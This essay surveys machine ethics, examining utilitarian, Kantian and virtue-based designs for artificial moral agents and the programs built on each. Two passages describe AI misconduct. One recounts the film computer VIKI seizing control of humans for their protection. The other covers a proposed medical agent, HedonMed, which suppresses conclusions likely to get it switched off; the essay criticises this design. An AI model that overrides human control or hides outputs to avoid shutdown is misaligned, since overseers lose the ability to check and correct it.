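# Utilitarian, Kantian and virtue-based machine ethics: which theory to build in

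## Machine ethics and the utilitarian machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines ethical principles, or a way of working them out, so that the machines behave acceptably without supervision. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. In their edited volume *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one around the room, while a Roomba moves around on its own.

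Machine ethics took shape as a field in 2005, when the AAAI, an American society for research in artificial intelligence, held a symposium on it. AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers from the meeting. The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed with a special issue in the summer of 2006. In that issue's *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask whether information that five workers are on one track and a child is on the other should affect where a driverless train steers. A machine that makes such judgements, or acts on them, without a person deciding each case is an artificial moral agent. Allen, Wallach and Smit leave open whether it would really be a moral agent, with a mind and free will. They see the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

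Most early proposals drew on three ethical theories. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Immanuel Kant's theory holds that an act is right only if the agent could will the principle behind it as a law for everyone. Virtue ethics starts from good character and practical wisdom rather than rules or outcomes.

There are also two ways to build a theory into a machine. In the top-down method, the designer programs a stated theory, while in the bottom-up method the machine learns moral behaviour from cases or experience. Utilitarianism seems well suited to the top-down method.

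### Moral arithmetic

Utilitarianism has one principle, so a machine that follows it never faces conflicting duties, and if two acts tie, either will do. It also demands impartiality, which people are bad at because they favour themselves and their friends, but which a program can have from the start. Its method is already a calculation. Jeremy Bentham, the theory's eighteenth-century founder, proposed a "hedonic calculus" that adds up pleasures and subtracts pains.

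Rival theories also need distinctions that are hard to program. Many treat killing as worse than letting die, or intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that nobody can formalise these notions coherently for every case, and that consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts only by their results, doesn't need them. If that's right, utilitarianism is convenient for programmers, though it could still be false.

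*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a utilitarian program built by a philosopher and two computer scientists. For each action, the user enters the people affected and rates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, on a five-step scale, and how likely it is, on a three-step scale. Jeremy converts the first rating into a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products, and displays the action with the highest total.

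Suppose a household robot can clean the living room now or tomorrow. Ann has guests coming this evening, Ben is asleep after a night shift, and Cal is studying.

| | Clean now | Clean tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Ben | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 |
| Cal | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Jeremy's answer is to wait. But the input screen has no place for how long a pleasure or displeasure lasts, and duration belongs in the full version of the sum:

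Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), added over everyone affected.

If Ann enjoys a clean room for four hours on either day, and the noise lasts half an hour, cleaning now scores 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 5.75 and waiting scores 2, which reverses the earlier answer. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all of the moral judgment lies in choosing the inputs.

The first design for a utilitarian robot avoided much of this by measuring health. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, sketched a home robot that reads its user's vital signs and scores outcomes from −1000 (death) to +1000 (optimal readings). A fever of 104°F might score −800. Planning software then picks the course of action with the highest expected utility, whether that is calling an ambulance or mopping the floor when nobody is likely to slip. To answer the objection that no machine could compute every consequence,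 Cloos used utility as the standard for whether an act is right and had a separate, approximate procedure choose the act. Version 1.0 serves a single user, and the calculation doesn't include a second person until version 3.0. The early Utilibot is therefore more like a nurse than a utilitarian, since it never has to trade one person's good against another's.

Those trades can cause problems. *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2009) uses the standard example of a doctor who could kill one healthy, lonely, unhappy person and use the organs to save five others. If we score death as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable for the five and somewhat pleasurable for the loner, and every outcome as very likely, killing the loner scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4. Leaving the loner alone scores 0.8 − 5 × 1.6 = −7.2, so Jeremy recommends the killing.

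A utilitarian will reply, fairly, that the sum leaves out everyone who would become afraid of hospitals. Jeremy can include them, and adding 69 people who each face a small chance of mild worry (−1 × 0.2) reverses the recommendation. But these small chances of worry then outweigh a net gain of four lives, because the scale makes death only twice as bad as a mild displeasure. A finer scale would fix that absurdity, but the loner's life would still depend on how many other people worry.

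Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a theory that a machine could follow: consistency, completeness, practicality and agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judged that utilitarianism passes the first three but fails the last, and they turned to a theory with several duties, taken from W. D. Ross.

### Grau's argument

The philosopher Grau, who published an earlier version of his essay in the 2006 special issue, is less quick to dismiss the utilitarian robot. He examines the question through the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which robots obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. VIKI, the central computer, comes to apply this law to humanity as a whole and sends its robots to take control of people for their own protection.

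Grau points out that VIKI seems to apply utilitarianism well. Nothing in the film suggests that its forecast of human self-destruction is wrong, and its robots try to avoid killing anyone. A viewer who still sides with the hero, Del Spooner, must therefore object to the theory or to robots acting on it, rather than to VIKI's calculations.

Spooner has an older grudge against robots. One of them once had to choose between rescuing him and rescuing a drowning girl. He had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%, and the robot went for him. Write M for the value of the man's survival and G for the girl's. Trying to save her has the higher expected value only if

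0.11 × G > 0.45 × M, which means G > 4.1 × M, roughly.

Her youth alone does not give her rescue the higher expected value. If Spooner has forty years left and she has seventy, trying to save him is worth 18 expected years of life and trying to save her is worth 7.7. Grau considers adding her greater capacity for joy and the grief of her friends and family, which might close the gap, but doubts that Spooner wants a better estimate, since Spooner is offended that the robot calculated at all.

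Bernard Williams made a well-known version of this complaint. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man's reason is that she is his wife *and* that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) traces much of his work to a worry that moral theory alienates people from their deepest values and projects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2019), a set of course notes, explains why utilitarianism is especially exposed to this worry. To be committed to something is to find it more important than other people's commitments, so a person who really weighed all commitments equally wouldn't have any. This objection, known as the integrity objection, applies even when utilitarianism picks the right act. Grau adds that a utilitarian can't escape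 it by allowing people to stop calculating in daily life, because the husband's devotion would still need an impartial justification.

Grau finds the objection powerful for human beings but thinks it has little force for robots. A person already has attachments when the theory demands impartiality, whereas a robot's designers decide, at least to a large extent, whether it will have any. He also concludes that if engineers can build a morally perfect robot with no need for a meaningful life of its own, it may be wrong to give it that need and then make it sacrifice everything to the general good.

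John Rawls's objection concerns the people a robot's actions affect, so no feature of the robot's psychology can remove it. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism takes a rule that makes sense within one life and applies it to a whole society. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist gets the healthy tooth, but the loner whom the doctor kills gets nothing, and the gains of the other five don't make up for that. In Rawls's words, the theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Grau concludes that robots shouldn't treat humans along utilitarian lines, and that a utilitarian machine would also be a poor adviser to people whose acts affect others.

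Grau then asks how robots should treat one another. If utilitarianism is wrong because it ignores the boundaries between individuals, it might suit beings that aren't individuals in the relevant sense. He has in mind robots that are sentient (able to have sensations and feelings) but lack an individual identity. He doesn't define that identity, though he suggests it might include self-awareness, responsiveness to reasons and free choice. He compares such robots to animals and borrows a position that Robert Nozick discussed without fully accepting. On this position, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but sacrificing an animal is permissible when the total benefit exceeds the loss. Grau argues that these robots should treat each other by utilitarian principles, and that humans should treat them that way too. A robot like the film's Sonny, who wonders what his life is for,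 would have a claim to more than utilitarian treatment.

### Does the division hold?

The claim about integrity is mostly right, but it covers only the robot. In Williams's example, the wife also has a hope, that her husband would act simply because she is his wife. Perhaps nobody needs that sort of devotion from a machine, but many robots will act on behalf of owners who have commitments. Allen and colleagues ask whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger when this delays its owner's tasks. A strictly utilitarian robot would give its owner's children no more weight than anyone else's, so it could override its owner's projects even if it were designed without projects or attachments of its own.

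Grau's argument about robots is weaker. Consider a robot that can feel pain but has no conception of itself. If another machine hurts it to spare five similar robots, one robot suffers and the others get the relief. This is the situation Rawls described, and it seems to require only separate subjects of experience, whether or not they can think about their own lives. Grau could reply that a being without a self has no claim against being used in this way, which is roughly what he says about animals. But his argument would then depend on the absence of claims, and he would need to explain why pain doesn't ground a claim by itself.

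Grau qualifies this position in a footnote. He agrees with the philosopher Frances Kamm that it is wrong to inflict great suffering on one animal to slightly reduce the suffering of many. Utilitarianism permits this if enough animals benefit. Grau is left with the more modest view that robots of this kind may sometimes bear losses for each other's sake, which is much weaker than a general permission to maximise utility.

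Grau suggests a general consequentialism for robots that feel nothing, under which they would maximise good outcomes. But it's hard to see whose good they would be maximising. If two such delivery robots are deciding which of them to wreck, the people who bear the losses are owners, customers and bystanders, and Grau has already ruled out treating people along utilitarian lines.

Finally, a robot would have to identify which kind of being it was dealing with before it could choose which ethics to apply. Anderson and Anderson raise a related difficulty, that a machine guiding its own behaviour by moral principles must determine whether it itself counts morally. Grau admits that nobody has an uncontroversial test for individual identity. These problems don't affect his ban on utilitarian treatment of humans, but they restrict utilitarian ethics to one class of machine, which engineers may never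 build and might not recognise if they did.

### The consequentialist reply

The ban depends on Rawls being right, which defenders of consequentialist machines don't have to grant. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for an artificial moral agent, chiefly because it always gives a verdict. He imagines two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway, car A with five occupants and car B with one. A third car, with a human driver, swerves towards A. If A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, more than five people are harmed. If B drives off the road, A can move into the empty lane, and perhaps only B's occupant is harmed. Two networked consequentialist cars would coordinate this at once. If B were instead designed always to protect its own passenger, it would stay in its lane and the five people in A would be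 harmed.

This shows clearly the harm partiality can do, but B's passenger is in much the same position as the loner in the hospital, and people who think a verdict is unjust won't be comforted to know that it was guaranteed. Della Foresta leaves most such objections to whichever version of consequentialism the designers choose.

In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) argue against Rawls that the absence of compensation doesn't settle anything, since each of the people in need is also a separate individual with only one life. Most people accept taxes that take from some to help others without compensating the payer. Chappell and Meissner also reject the charge that utilitarians see people as interchangeable containers of happiness, which Chappell answers at length in *Value Receptacles*. A utilitarian can value each person separately, regret the harm to the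 one who loses, and still judge that the gains to others outweigh it. This seems a good answer about what utilitarians value, but it does less for the loner, who wants to stay alive and gains nothing from being regretted. The tax example shows only that some uncompensated burdens are fair, which Rawls never denied.

A better reply for machines, which Chappell and Meissner mention in passing, is that people might agree to utilitarian trades in advance. Before the six people in the two cars know which seats they will get, each has a one-in-six chance of being the victim if the cars protect the greater number, compared with five in six if B always protects its passenger. All six should therefore choose the consequentialist cars. This is an advantage over the hospital case, because carmakers could publish the policy and passengers could accept it before they set off. But similar reasoning can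 support the organ harvest, provided people are more likely to need an organ than to lose one that way, and few would sign up for that. Consent in advance probably justifies some machines of this kind, in settings where the risks are spread evenly and people can decline to take part, but it wouldn't justify VIKI, which didn't ask for anyone's consent.

Another defence puts ordinary moral rules back into the machine. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes a future medical agent, HedonMed, that follows everyday rules when it lacks the time or information to calculate. William Bauer has also proposed a two-level utilitarian machine. HedonMed counts a patient's autonomy as an important part of welfare and overrides it only on rare occasions. It also "satisfices", or looks for an acceptable outcome without insisting on the best. The paper defines an acceptable outcome as one that makes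 some people happier without making anyone unhappy, which would rule out killing the loner. But in the paper's own example, HedonMed would withhold a painkiller from Paul if Peter needed the drug to survive. Most people would agree with that choice, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition because it leaves Paul in pain.

So the everyday rules protect the loner, but HedonMed is designed to replace them with its own calculation once it has enough time and information. Its safeguard against shocking conclusions is that people might switch it off. If HedonMed predicts that a decision will seem so inhumane that everyone involved would agree to switch it off, it has a decisive reason not to return that decision. The proposal presents this as a way of keeping the machine aligned with its users, but it also means that users would never see the conclusions they most needed to check.

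## The Kantian machine and the universal-law test

HedonMed sets aside its everyday rules when its calculation goes against them. In Kant's theory, the rules don't depend on a calculation. The principle a person acts on is her maxim, and the Formula of Universal Law requires that she be able to will her maxim as a law for everyone. This formula is the first of several versions of Kant's supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative. In one of his examples, a person borrows money by promising to repay it but doesn't intend to. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises and the borrower would get nothing.

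At the 2005 symposium, the philosopher Thomas Powers suggested in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a machine could run the universal-law test by checking the maxim of a possible action for consistency. The machine would class the action as forbidden if its maxim fails, permissible if its maxim passes, and obligatory if the maxim of leaving it undone fails.

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in the 2006 special issue, Powers (2011) argues that a theory like Kant's suits machines because it produces rules for action, and rules are computationally tractable. Roughly, a computer can work through them with the time and memory it has. A utilitarian machine has to estimate how each option will affect everyone, while a Kantian one seems to need only a maxim and a test. Powers aims only for a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, not a conscience, and adds that a great many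 humans may do no better.

### Three readings of the test

Powers considered three accounts of how the test works. The simplest is mere consistency, in which the machine deduces what to do from the facts by ordinary logic. The main worry, which Powers raised in his 2005 paper, is that this test may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. It would forbid "I will lock the door and leave it unlocked" but not false promising, because logic alone doesn't rule out a world in which everyone promises falsely. A contradiction appears only when we add that people stop lending to borrowers who never repay. Powers suggested giving the machine subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, but then its verdicts depend on which rules it is given.

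Another reading treats the test as commonsense practical reasoning, which works with defaults, or conclusions that stand unless a new fact cancels them. If I borrow your car, I conclude that I should return it when you ask, but I withdraw that conclusion if I see that you're drunk. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, unlike ordinary logic, where a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. A machine that reasoned this way could hold a rule against breaking promises without having to list every exception in advance.

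The last reading is coherence, modelled on belief revision, the study of how to accept a new belief that conflicts with old ones while giving up as little as possible. The machine would presumably compare a new maxim with all those it already accepts, and drop or adjust something if they conflicted. This is closer to how thoughtful people deliberate, but the result depends on the starting point, so a machine that began with a coherent set of bad maxims could keep adding more.

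Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, note that Powers gave no details of a formalisation or a program. They wrote a program for a different formula, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. They interpreted this as requiring that anyone an action uses as a means also benefit from its goal. If Bob gives Alice flowers only to make Celia happy, the program rejects the gift even though everyone gains. It accepts the gift once Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals.

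### Singh's program

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) was the first full implementation of the universal-law test. Singh first had to decide which kind of contradiction makes a maxim fail. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in a world where everyone adopted the maxim. This works for promises, which depend on a shared practice, but not for violence. For example, everyone could physically follow the maxim of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Singh therefore used Christine Korsgaard's practical reading, on which a maxim fails if universalising it defeats its purpose. If all mothers killed their crying children, this mother might not have survived her own infancy to get the sleep she wanted.

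The program turns the practical reading into four definitions:

- A maxim has three parts, written (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
- A person wills a maxim if she does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective for her if she achieves G if and only if she wills the maxim.
- If everyone's willing the maxim would make it ineffective for her, she must not act on it.

Singh used about 100 lines of code to add these to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. The system unexpectedly became inconsistent when it applied the formula to maxims whose circumstances already contained the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh excluded these maxims, arguing that they can't guide anyone's action.

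Singh then tested the system on a standard objection to Kant, that his ban on lying would also ban jokes. The proof about lying assumes that if everyone lies about something, nobody will believe what they say about it. A liar can't achieve his goal unless someone believes him. Universal lying would therefore defeat the goal, so the program forbids the lie. A joker also says something false, but his goal is to amuse, which doesn't depend on belief, so the program permits the joke. Singh didn't need to add an exception for jokes, because the difference in goals was enough to separate the two cases.

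The next case is less convincing. A murderer comes to your door looking for Sara, who is hiding inside, and you want to say that she's out. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the test seems to forbid the lie. Korsgaard replied that this murderer is hiding his intentions and supposes that you don't know who he is, so he would still believe you even if everyone lied to people who were lying to them. Singh's program also permits the lie, but not by Korsgaard's argument. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions behind her argument are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. Korsgaard accepted that her argument fails if the murderer announces his plan, and thought you should then refuse to answer. It's hard to see what in the proof would depend on whether he announces it.

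Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a system is faithful to Kant. They check, for instance, that obligations never contradict each other, that an obligation for one person holds for others, and that the system can forbid both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. Singh's version passes all eight. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, which Singh programmed for the comparison, passes two, and the underlying logic without any Kantian axiom passes none. Singh's version improves on Kroy's, but Singh chose the tests and checked the program against them while writing it, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the program would handle new cases well.

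### Karli's promise

Singh's definition of an effective maxim has an odd feature. It says that you reach the goal *only* if you will the maxim, whereas most goals can be reached in several ways. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, replaces it with a claim about causes. Anyone who does something for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of that purpose. Olson also assumes that a rational person who wills something wills whatever follows from it, and never wills both a thing and its opposite. The test is then:

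A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills the maxim and also wills that it be a universal law.

In the main example, Karli considers making a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money to travel. The proof needs three background facts:

- Somebody besides Karli wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets a person money only if the other person believes it.
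- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

With these in place, the proof runs as follows.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money make a false promise to someone. Since somebody else wants travel money, that person makes a false promise in the world she imagines.
2. In that world, therefore, nobody believes promises to repay.
3. So promising doesn't get anyone travel money, and Karli's promise to Jan won't get her any.
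4. But Karli also wills her own maxim, which commits her to holding that her promise *will* get her the money.
5. She has willed that the promise both does and doesn't cause her to have the money. This is a contradiction, and the maxim is impermissible.

The method is attractive because none of the background facts is about right or wrong, so an engineer doesn't have to tell the machine that false promises are immoral. The engineer still has to tell it how promises work, though, and the third fact is false. People make false promises every day, and other people go on lending money.

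The third fact is also so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. If one false promise destroys all trust, then Karli's own promise to Jan destroys it. Her plan contradicts itself even if nobody copies her, so the proof could go straight from her maxim to step 2. Kant's test is supposed to catch people who make exceptions of themselves, whose plans work because others don't behave the same way, but Karli's plan, as Olson has formalised it, would fail even if she were the only liar.

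A more realistic premise would be that people believe promises as long as most borrowers keep them. Karli's promise would then do no damage by itself, and the universal law would matter again. Powers noted in 2006 that promising survives occasional breaches. Olson cites this point and concedes that the logic can't yet express it, because the logic has symbols for "all" and "some" but none for "most" or "few". Adding them would make the proof harder. The current proof needs only one other person who wants travel money, but the new one would need enough of them to wreck the practice of lending. If only a handful of people wanted to travel, Karli's maxim might pass. Singh makes a weaker assumption about trust than Olson does, namely that people stop believing a statement when *everyone* lies about it.

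Olson's system can also err when it lacks information. It permits any maxim that leads to no contradiction, so a machine that had no information about trust would permit Karli's promise. Powers's worry about the bare consistency test therefore still applies, but now it concerns the machine's information.

Olson applies the same method to murder. Karli plans to kill a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted the job more than they wanted Karli alive would kill her, and she wouldn't hold it for long. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it. A simple rule against causing harm would need a special exception for surgery. But the murder proof depends on Karli wanting security. If a killer wanted revenge and didn't care about surviving it,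 their purpose wouldn't be defeated by everyone else killing for revenge too.

In the last example, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has more leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help from others, at least in infancy or illness. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would be dead and couldn't will anything. Olson concludes that she must help somebody at some time. Kantians call this an imperfect duty because it leaves open whom to help and when. But read literally, the formula for this duty obliges Karli to help someone *in order to have leisure time*, because Olson's definition of obligation reverses the act and keeps the purpose. Olson criticizes earlier systems for ignoring people's reasons for acting, so this seems worth fixing.

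### Describing the maxim

Singh's program and Olson's logic both start from a maxim that somebody has already written. But any action fits many descriptions, and the verdict can depend on which one the machine receives. Singh describes a man who resolves to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted this maxim, only the John Does would lie, people would still trust each other, and the maxim would pass. Philosophers call this tailoring. To reject the maxim because a person's name isn't morally relevant, a program would need a definition of moral relevance, and Singh doesn't have one.

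Innocent actions can also fail the test. Critics of Kant say that if a man's maxim is to marry a man because he is a man himself and wants to spend his life with him, universalising it would end human reproduction. Kantians answer that the relevant circumstance is that he loves the other man. This is surely the better description, but choosing it requires knowing what marriage is for. The choice of description would matter even more for a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Singh leaves turning such a situation into a maxim to a future "input parser". That component would have to decide whether the hospital belongs in the maxim, which is a large part of the moral question.

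Olson tries to prevent tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims. The logic then has no separate place to record that, for example, someone extracted a promise by threats. Leaving circumstances out also doesn't prevent people from tailoring the description of the act. Karli could truthfully describe her murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and Olson accepts that this maxim might pass the test. Olson admits that finding the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

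Sanwoolu (2025) thinks that language models could supply something like the practical judgment needed to apply Kant's test. The test doesn't specify which facts to include in the maxim, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that one more fact can always reverse a verdict. Causing pain is wrong unless it is a legal punishment for an offence, but even then it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. On Sanwoolu's account, people handle this by moving back and forth between a general rule and the particular case, revising the rule as they go. For machines, Sanwoolu proposes the transformer, the design behind current language models, which interprets each word in the light of the words around it. It can distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down".

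Sanwoolu tested this in 2024 by asking Google's Gemini for the maxim of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first answered that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wasted energy, and that this failed the universal-law test. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini offered three. Using whatever appliances are available would probably fail. Using the oven because he couldn't afford a better one might pass or fail, depending on the framing. Using it just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass.

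As Sanwoolu says, the mention of Harry's finances is a sign that the model can respond to relevant facts. But the exchange is also a good example of tailoring. Harry baked one loaf, and whether he did wrong depends on which of four maxims he picks. Sanwoolu notes that Gemini's reasons were about bad consequences, which isn't how Kant's test works. A current model would probably reason better, and might well choose the most honest of the four descriptions. But it would then make most of the moral judgment in choosing the description, before it applied the universal-law test.

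### Is it Kantian to build one?

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building even a successful Kantian machine would be a mistake by Kant's own standards. White presents the argument as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, and a free agent is able to act wrongly. Machine ethicists want a machine that always acts rightly because its program leaves it no alternative, and such a machine isn't free. If they built a free one, they would create a being with dignity to serve their own purposes, and so treat it merely as a means. It would also be entitled to rights and equal standing, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists don't want to grant.

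The argument about using the machine is incomplete, because Kant's formula forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. People often have children partly for reasons of their own without wronging them, since the wrong depends on how they treat the child afterwards. An engineer who made a free machine to do a job, and then respected its right to refuse the job, wouldn't obviously have broken the rule.

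White goes much further and argues that we are morally required to create fully autonomous machines, and that we would have to give the right kind of machine human rights. White agrees with Tonkens that a genuine Kantian agent must be able to act immorally, and concludes that machine ethics has had the wrong goal. White's position is consistent, but the duty to create such machines is hard to accept. The categorical imperative governs how we treat rational beings, and it isn't clear why it should oblige us to create more of them. White's proposal also doesn't help the people who started the discussion, because designers of machines such as driverless cars don't want them to be free to harm people.

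Sanwoolu's answer, which is more useful to them, separates following Kantian principles from being a Kantian agent. A small child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it acts as honesty requires, although she doesn't yet understand why. Similarly, engineers can constrain a machine by the universal-law test without holding it responsible for what it does. Such a machine has no free will for its makers to disrespect, so Tonkens's objection to using it doesn't apply. Powers likewise asks for a mere simulacrum. A strict Kantian will say that the machine's actions have no moral worth because it doesn't act out of respect for the moral law. But the people it deals with mostly need it to keep its promises.

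It is still unclear whose will the machine is testing. Karli's duty to help others follows from her own need for help. A machine that could look after itself might, without contradiction, will a world in which nobody helps anybody. To derive the duty, it would have to test maxims as if it had human needs and could die like a human being. Sanwoolu's suggestion for training fits this, since the machine would learn by observing how a Kantian person forms and tests maxims. But its designers would first have to find people who reason that way and agree on which of their maxims were right.

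## Machines that learn virtues

Virtue ethics has always relied on learning from good people. It holds that the right act is what a virtuous person would do, meaning someone with settled habits such as courage, honesty and fairness. Aristotle, the main source of the theory in the West, thought people acquire these habits through practice. The habits usually lie between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Finding the right point takes practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Aristotle thought young people lack it because it comes from experience. Virtues contribute to *eudaimonia*, usually translated as flourishing, which means a life that goes well as a whole rather than a feeling of happiness.

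Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that virtue ethics fits machine learning because people develop virtues through experience, and a learning program also improves through experience. They add that real situations aren't labelled as moral problems. On a full bus, for example, noticing an elderly woman is harder than knowing that you should offer her your seat. A machine would have to notice her before it could add up utilities or test a maxim.

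In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) emphasises that a thing's virtues depend on its function. A good knife is sharp because it is made for cutting, and a companion robot for old people needs different traits from a self-driving car. Stenseke also cites a survey of more than fifty programs in machine ethics, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics.

### Copying good people

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that we understand a word like "honesty" by pointing to people who are honest. We pick out these people, called moral exemplars, because we admire them. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, put this idea into formal logic:

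- A learner admires another agent's action if the action pleases the learner and the learner believes that its total utility is positive.
- An agent becomes an exemplar for the learner after the learner has admired it a set number of times.
- The learner looks for what the exemplar's situations have in common. If the exemplar is honest with Jack and honest with Jill, the learner infers a trait of being honest with everyone.
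- The learner adopts the trait.

In one simulation, a seller accurately describes one new item and one old one. The learner already counts the seller as an exemplar. When someone asks the learner about another item, it answers truthfully after 3.6 seconds of computation.

But the trait it learns is to state its beliefs when it also believes that doing so has positive utility. If it expected telling the truth to do more harm than good, this trait would give it no reason to do so. The definition of admiration also depends on utility, and Stenseke concludes that consequentialism drives the model.

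Berberich and Diepold would use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches an exemplar, works out which rewards would best explain the exemplar's behaviour, and then trains itself on those rewards. They considered Plutarch's biographies and religious texts as data, but judged that these contain too few examples and that the situations are too unlike ours. They suggest recording many living people in test situations, and expect the participants to behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them.

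Someone still has to pick the exemplars. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could choose its own democratically, which is a fair procedure but doesn't prevent a majority from admiring the wrong people. The philosopher William Bauer also objects that an imitator can only be as good as its exemplar. Stenseke replies that a pupil may judge better than the teacher, and that we can learn from bad people how not to behave. Both replies seem right about people, but a machine could do either only if it had some standard of good behaviour besides the exemplar.

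### Learning from a reward

K. G. Coleman proposed such a standard in 2001. On this view, all of an agent's actions aim at a single end, and its virtues are the traits that help it reach that end. For a machine, the end could be a score that stands for flourishing. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, turned this idea into a working program with six parts:

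1. The *input network* classifies a situation and passes it to the relevant virtue. A call for help from someone drowning goes to courage.
2. The *virtue network* chooses a response. In the simplest case it is a single artificial neuron with two possible outputs, such as "rescue" and "ignore".
3. The agent performs the *action*.
4. The *outcome network* classifies what happened, for instance as praise or blame.
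5. The *eudaimonic reward system* checks whether the outcome raised or lowered the agent's score. The designer decides what the score measures.
6. The *phronetic learning system* strengthens the tendency that produced the action if the score rose, and weakens it if the score fell.

Stenseke tested a simple version in a simulated world called BridgeWorld. Its agents live on a central island, and each day they cross one of four bridges to look for food, which grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. On each trip out, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water. Finding food adds 1.25 units to an agent's reserve, and every agent eats one unit a day or starves.

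The agents face three dilemmas. An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask another, which may tell the truth or lie. One that has fallen in can call for help from the others that used the same bridge that day. A hungry one can beg for food. Helping never benefits the helper at the time, but any agent may need help later, so a population of selfish agents does badly.

Three virtues, each with a value between −1 and +1, determine the responses. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and shares food if its generosity is above 0. For courage, the threshold is the stream level *s*, which is set at random between −1 and +1 for each fall. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than *s*. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2, and if it fails, both agents drown.

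These rules give courage an exact golden mean. If nobody tries, one of the two agents survives. If one tries, the expected number of survivors is

2 × (1 − *s*)/2 = 1 − *s*,

which is more than one only when *s* is below 0. The value of courage that saves the most lives is therefore 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness.

Honesty and generosity, however, work more like on/off switches. An agent with an honesty of 0.1 tells the truth as reliably as one with 0.9, and a generous agent gives food away without checking whether it will starve as a result. Only courage makes an agent's response depend on the circumstances, although sensitivity to context was one of the main attractions of virtue ethics.

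Stenseke compared four kinds of agent. The first didn't learn. The second was selfish, and raised its score by refusing to help and lowered it by helping. The third gained points from praise and lost them from blame, and the other agents praised rescuing, sharing and telling the truth. The fourth combined selfish and selfless goals. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, an agent with the same goal and a higher score. New agents replaced those that died and usually inherited the average of two other agents' virtues, so even the population that didn't learn could evolve.

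Each run had 100 agents and lasted 1,000 days. The table shows average death rates over ten runs. Stenseke divides the number of deaths per day by five, so a rate of 2 means ten deaths a day.

| Agents | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | not run |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 4.076 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 2.286 |
| Selfish/selfless hybrid | 1.843 | 1.803 |

The hybrid did best, with about nine deaths a day. Learning from praise and blame did little better than no learning, and the gap is small compared with the variation between the no-learning runs (standard deviation 0.508). Stenseke attributes this weak result to praise encouraging reckless rescues and excessive giving. In the population that didn't learn, the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die before they could pass on their virtues.

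Copying successful agents, or exemplars, helped the hybrid slightly but made the selfish agents much worse, because copying spreads whatever behavior scores well. So the designer's choice of score mattered far more than the copying.

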